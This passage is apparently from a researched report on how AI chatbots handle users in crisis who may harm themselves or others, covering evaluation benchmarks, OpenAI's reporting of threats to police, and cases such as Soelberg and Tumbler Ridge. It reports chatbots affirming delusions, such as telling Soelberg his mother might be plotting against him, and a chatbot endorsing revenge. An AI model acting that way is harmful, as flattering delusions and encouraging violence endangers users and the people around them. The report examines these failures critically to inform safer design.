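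The reply's biggest omission is that it never asks about safety. The user says that the aircraft are inserting unwanted thoughts and begs for it to stop. A clinician would want to know what those thoughts are, since they might be telling the user to hurt themselves or somebody else, and whether the user has considered any way of making it stop. OpenAI files this conversation under delusions, and the user has not mentioned suicide, but since the reply offers a crisis number, it should also ask whether the user is in crisis.

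The reply also contradicts the belief more bluntly than the psychiatrists in acute care would. Saying "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts" may relieve a user who is half in doubt, but a user who is certain may conclude that the assistant doesn't understand or has joined the other side. The bluntness is defensible here because the user is asking for help and the claim it denies is both false and the one that frightens them most. The middle course would probably dispute the same claim.

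The reply's length is harder to defend. It is more than 300 words long, with headings, a five-step exercise and a list of people to contact. Someone in a panic is unlikely to read all of it, and the best question, about which part feels most frightening, comes at the end. A version with only the first few sentences, a question about safety and that last question would be easier to answer.

### What happens to people afterwards

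There is little evidence that any of this helps. The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, published in 2025, tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on conversations that experts had helped to write. The trial enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. This result is encouraging about chatbots as a treatment for symptoms, but it is a poor guide to suicidal crises because the trial wasn't designed to measure them and staff monitored the conversations. Comparison with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of getting any attention.

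Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis, most of them to ChatGPT. Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers count as a positive step. About 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers take as a sign that the crisis had eased. None called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one person said the repeated referrals were frustrating.

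The respondents volunteered through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of users in crisis. Each described one memorable occasion from memory, and 79% were satisfied with how it had gone. People whom a chatbot had seriously harmed were less likely to take part, and only four respondents had been actively suicidal at the time. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show how many would have phoned a friend anyway. It does show that a conversation with a chatbot can come before contact with people rather than replace it.

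### The risk of dependence

The same survey shows why replacement is a danger. A third of the respondents went to a chatbot because they feared people would judge them, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. A chatbot that never judges or gets tired removes both fears for an evening without disproving them. Someone who feels like a burden may keep believing it because they never call their sister and learn that she would have wanted to hear from them.

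OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company trains its models to point these users back towards other people. In its sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT writes that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. This question is useful because the answer may reveal what the user is afraid of.

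In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) warns that people can get worse even when no message is unsafe. They may lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively, withdraw from others and think about little except the conversation. Every reply in the worked example could be safe on its own, and the user could still get worse if they had the same conversation every night for two months.

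Abruptly ending the conversation may not help. Morrin notes that ending psychotherapy too early is associated with worse outcomes, and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt someone who is calming down. Both findings suggest ending conversations gradually, though neither proves that a chatbot does harm by stopping abruptly. When a user returns with the same crisis for the fifth time, an assistant could acknowledge the pattern, ask whether the user has told someone close to them yet, such as a sister, and focus on helping the user contact that person.

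### How experts judge a reply, and where they disagree

VERA-MH, the test that Bentley and colleagues used, is the most developed public attempt to define a good answer. Its scoring guide covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the person to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of what an AI can do. A rater marks each of the five as best practice, as suboptimal but unlikely to do harm, or as having a high potential for harm.

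Six clinicians applied the guide, with three rating each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one of the three dissented on about a quarter of the ratings, which means 17% of pairs disagreed. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54 on the same scale if they rated about half the responses desirable. A detailed guide with training seems to make experts more consistent, though the two groups rated different conversations.

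When two VERA-MH raters did disagree, the most common split was also the most extreme: one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". They disagreed most about guidance to human care, which is the difficult part of answering the example message. Under the guide, failing to name a specific crisis service is potentially harmful, but the chatbot should also address the person's reasons for avoiding such services. A reply that respects the writer's objection for the first few messages could please one rater and alarm another.

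Warmth is even harder to score. In the delusion study by Aquilina and colleagues, human raters agreed well on whether a reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or suggested help (0.77 to 0.88), but much less on qualities such as whether it validated or dismissed the person's emotions (0.27 to 0.49). Developers can therefore train and test a model much more reliably on whether it suggests help than on whether it sounds caring.

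VERA-MH also uses language models as judges, so that anyone can run it cheaply. The models' ratings matched the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians' ratings matched one another. But depending on the model, they missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm. The clinicians work for Spring Health, which developed the test. They found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic.

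A better scoring guide would not settle some disagreements, because they are about values. Saltz and Leibowicz, who prepared their primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have been suicidal, found no common position on what makes a good response to a crisis or when to involve other services. People disagree sharply about "active rescue", which means sending emergency services to someone who hasn't asked for them. It may save a life, but some minorities face a higher risk of police violence. Companies also differ on whether an assistant should keep talking to the user. In early 2026, Google's published policy was to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a message looked very likely to involve suicide, while OpenAI had ChatGPT offer calming exercises and continue the conversation.

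The workshop's participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to grade their own systems by their own rules. Morrin would go further and stop relying on transcripts alone, because two people can write the same words in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Researchers would also ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to keep chatting, then find out how they slept and whether they got help. With consent, researchers could link transcripts to health records and compare different ways of ending a difficult conversation.

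## When the person may also hurt others

Some people who blame an enemy for their despair also want the enemy to suffer. Someone who expects to die soon no longer fears prison or death, which deter most people from violence. They may also want their death to count for something, and an attack can look like a way to make others notice. Online subcultures that revere mass killers encourage that idea.

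A persecutory delusion can also lead to violence. Someone who believes that a neighbour is poisoning them, for example, may think of an attack as self-defence.

A person may be a danger to others without hating them. A parent who is certain that civilisation is about to collapse may think of killing their children to spare them from it. Forensic psychiatrists call such killings "altruistic" because the parent believes they are an act of mercy. An assistant that looks only for anger would miss this risk.

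In the example message, the user blames "they" for rigging everything but threatens nobody. If the middle sentence read, "I'd rather be gone before it does, and I won't be going alone," the user could mean a suicide pact, an attack on the supposed plotters or the killing of a family. The user could also be saying, clumsily, that many other people feel the same.

### What the records of attackers show

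Researchers often find that mass attackers had been suicidal and had told someone about their plans. The table shows three American datasets: a 2004 study of school attackers by the Secret Service and the Department of Education, a 2018 FBI study of active shooters, and the Violence Project, a database of mass public shooters built by Jillian Peterson and James Densley.

| Dataset | Attackers | Suicidal before the attack | Disclosed their plans |
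|---|---|---|---|
| School attackers, 1974–2000 | 41 | 78% | Someone else knew in 81% of attacks |
| FBI, 2000–2013 | 63 | 48% | 56% |
| Violence Project, 1966–2019 | 172 | 30% | 48% |

The Violence Project counts another 39% of attackers as suicidal during the attack, meaning that they intended to die in it. The figures differ partly because researchers defined suicidality differently and partly because young attackers are more often suicidal. Hindsight may also inflate the figures, since investigators search an attacker's life for warning signs that nobody would look for in other people's lives.

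Very few people who consider suicide kill anyone else, so it would be a serious mistake to infer from these figures that a suicidal person is likely to do so. About 13 million American adults seriously consider suicide each year. Even if ten people a year committed mass shootings and all of them had been suicidal, they would be fewer than one in a million of those adults. Murder-suicides are more common and usually involve a partner or relative. They account for an estimated 1,000 to 1,500 deaths a year in the United States, including the killers. Each involves at least two deaths, so there are at most about 750 killers a year, or about one for every 17,000 adults who seriously consider suicide.

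An assistant should therefore not treat a suicidal person as a threat to others. That would be wrong almost every time, and it would confirm the fear of being dangerous or shameful that stops many people from telling anyone they are suicidal. The more useful finding is that many attackers told someone beforehand, because some may now tell an assistant.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself at their shared home in Greenwich, Connecticut. His troubles began long before he used ChatGPT. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcohol problems, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

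He posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. He called the chatbot "Bobby", considered it his best friend and believed they would meet again in the afterlife. When he worried that he might be losing his mind, it assured him that he was sane and put his delusion risk at "near zero". It agreed that new packaging on a vodka bottle fitted a covert attempt to kill him. When he told it that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, it said it believed him. It also said a restaurant receipt contained symbols connected with his mother and a demon, and it suggested a way to test whether she was a spy.

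In these exchanges, the chatbot helped turn his vague fear into a suspicion of one particular person, who lived in the same house. The warning sign was his belief that someone within reach was trying to kill him. The chats that have become public contain no discussion of killing her or himself, so a filter that looked for threats could have passed all of them.

In December 2025 the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT accepted and built on every delusion her son brought to it. The public chats support much of that description, but her son chose which ones to post, and they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

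### The participant who threatened OpenAI's staff

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people. One of them came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. This participant was in love with the chatbot and felt watched. They died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues also quote a chatbot's reply to a user, possibly the same one, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. He wrote that he would kill the people responsible or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and said that if he still wanted revenge after that, he should take it with her beside him.

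The reply looks a little like de-escalation because it suggests a delay. But it treats the murder of the girlfriend as fact and approves of revenge if the attempt to revive her fails.

Replies like this are part of a pattern in the logs. The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind violent messages 59.6% of the time, almost as often as for suicidal messages. But they seldom discouraged the violence and sometimes encouraged it. A model can evidently learn to comfort people in distress without learning that anger at another person may need a different reply.

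### What changes in the reply

The assistant should still ask about suicide first, but when the person mentions an enemy within reach, revenge, or sparing others from what is coming, it should also ask about other people. For the altered message, it could write:

> "I'm glad you told me this. Are you thinking of killing yourself? And when you say you won't be going alone, are you thinking of hurting anyone else?"

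The second question is as direct as the first and doesn't accuse the person of anything. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients, although indulging a revenge fantasy may make things worse. The assistant can therefore ask what happened and how the person feels about it, but it shouldn't help them imagine the attack.

The assistant should also withhold more than it would from someone who is only suicidal. This includes information about weapons and about the target, such as where somebody works or when they usually get home. Information about the target is easier to overlook because much of it is harmless in other conversations. An assistant that helps decide whether a person is guilty also helps choose a target, as ChatGPT did when it examined Soelberg's receipt.

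Arguing about the enemy is likely to fail for the same reasons as arguing about the collapse, and it could make the person angrier. If they ask what the assistant thinks, it should answer in one sentence and return to safety. Suppose a user writes that their mother is poisoning them and they have to stop her:

> "I don't believe she's poisoning you, but I can tell you're scared, and I'm worried that one of you will get hurt. Could you go somewhere away from her tonight? A doctor could check how you're feeling physically."

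Going somewhere else makes sense whether or not the suspicion is true. It separates the two people without requiring the user to give up the belief first. A doctor who checks for poisoning will also see how frightened the patient is.

A friend who comes over is often the best help for a suicidal person, but the friend could be in danger if the person is armed and angry, or is suspicious of them. The assistant should instead urge the person to move away from any weapon and call the emergency number. It should also keep replying, because someone who is still talking may still be undecided.

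OpenAI reported that in its May 2026 tests, safe responses to users who might harm others improved by 16% in long single conversations and by 52% across several conversations. The gain in long single conversations was smaller than the gain for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT may have already been handling threats to others better, or its responses to them may be harder to improve.

### What OpenAI does after a flag

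A threat to someone else can also set off a process that the user doesn't see. OpenAI has described its version in the most detail. By August 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI's human reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat to someone else.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current steps. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

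On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but no one can confirm that from the total alone. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing outcomes.

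The company also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats when someone appears to be fixating on violence. It may temporarily pause the accounts of people who have several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures make sense for a user who keeps asking for help with an attack, but for someone who is also suicidal, they have the same drawback as ending any other chat. A partial refusal would avoid this drawback and give a human reviewer time to look at the case.

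### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a staff member at her former school before taking her own life. Another 27 people were injured, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered telling the police. They did not report it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated what to do, and some wanted to contact the police, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

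She got around the ChatGPT ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack, when her name became public. A ban without a report can leave everyone worse off, because it ends the conversation the company was watching without alerting anyone who could help.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have reported the account under the looser criteria it had adopted by the time of the letter. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't reported it. The German broadcaster DW reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI published its policy a few days later, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised it for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge or any other case.

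British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in September over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy." The lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. The province wants damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

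Outsiders can't yet judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that, according to the province's attorney general, the company has refused to share the chat history. No one knows what the police would have done with a report in June, either. But the case does show a weakness in requiring a threat to be imminent. An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, even if the person is already thinking about it seriously.

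### Arguments over reporting

Reporting threats can protect someone who doesn't know they are in danger. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT about a break-up and was soon threatening to rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*'s coverage. Police checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. It is unknown whether he would have attacked her, but the police had good reason to step in, and her screenshots gave them evidence beyond the chat.

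A case in Brazil is harder to assess. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's report about him reached Brazil through the FBI. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. If he meant what he wrote, the report may have saved the boy's life. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

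That objection applies beyond Brazil, since the chat records in the Florida case also lacked ChatGPT's replies. Chatbots sometimes encourage violence, so the replies could show whether the user or the chatbot proposed a plan. They might also show that the user was writing a story. A company that reports someone should hand over both sides of the exchange, even if the replies make its own product look bad.

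False alarms are a bigger problem with violence than with suicide, because violent plans are rarer and a mistaken report does more harm than an unnecessary question. A police visit can be dangerous. About one in five of the people killed in *The Washington Post*'s count of fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015 had shown signs of mental illness. A frightened person who believes the authorities are part of a plot may react badly to officers at the door. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm suing OpenAI, notes the company's milder argument that unannounced police visits could distress a young person. The risk of distress is a good reason to set a high threshold for contacting the police, though distress is a small harm compared with a killing.

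Reporting could also stop people from disclosing violent thoughts, which would leave nobody to talk them out of acting. The writer of the example message already suspects the hotlines, and a visit from the police after a private chat would seem to confirm that suspicion. Nobody has measured how many users keep quiet for this reason, but therapists have faced the same problem for 50 years.

### The duty that binds therapists

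In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other states adopted some form of this duty, while some only permit therapists to warn.

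The table compares California's current rule with OpenAI's policy.

| | Therapist in California | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A serious threat of physical violence against an identifiable victim | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Must the person identify a victim? | Yes, at least indirectly | No |
| Must the danger be imminent? | No | Yes |
| Who receives the warning | The victim and the police | The police |
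| Source of the obligation | State law | Company policy |

OpenAI's rule is broader than California's in that it can cover someone who talks about attacking a school without naming it. But it may not cover a clear threat to attack a named person months from now. California's rule is better on this point because a serious threat counts whatever its date.

There are good reasons not to simply extend the therapists' duty to AI companies. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what they meant and can see them again. They can also arrange treatment or a hospital stay instead of calling the police. A company's reviewer reads the text of a stranger who may be joking and may be in another country. But the reviewer can read the whole conversation, and the company can have the assistant ask a follow-up question before anyone decides what to do.

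The duty may also cause harm. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn others raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that patients stopped talking about violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of state-level crime rates, which change for many reasons, and it includes no data on what happened in therapy. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always means fewer deaths.

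The safest compromise is probably to report serious threats against a particular person or place, even if no date is set, and to handle hateful or despairing talk that contains no such threat within the conversation. Where a mobile mental health team is available and nobody is in immediate danger, it may be better to send that team first than an armed officer.

Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, and an assistant should be equally honest. If a user asks whether it will report them, it shouldn't answer "This is just between us," because that could be false. A better answer on ChatGPT would be, "I can't call anyone myself, but staff at OpenAI may read this, and they can tell the police if they think you might hurt someone. I'd still like to hear what's going on."
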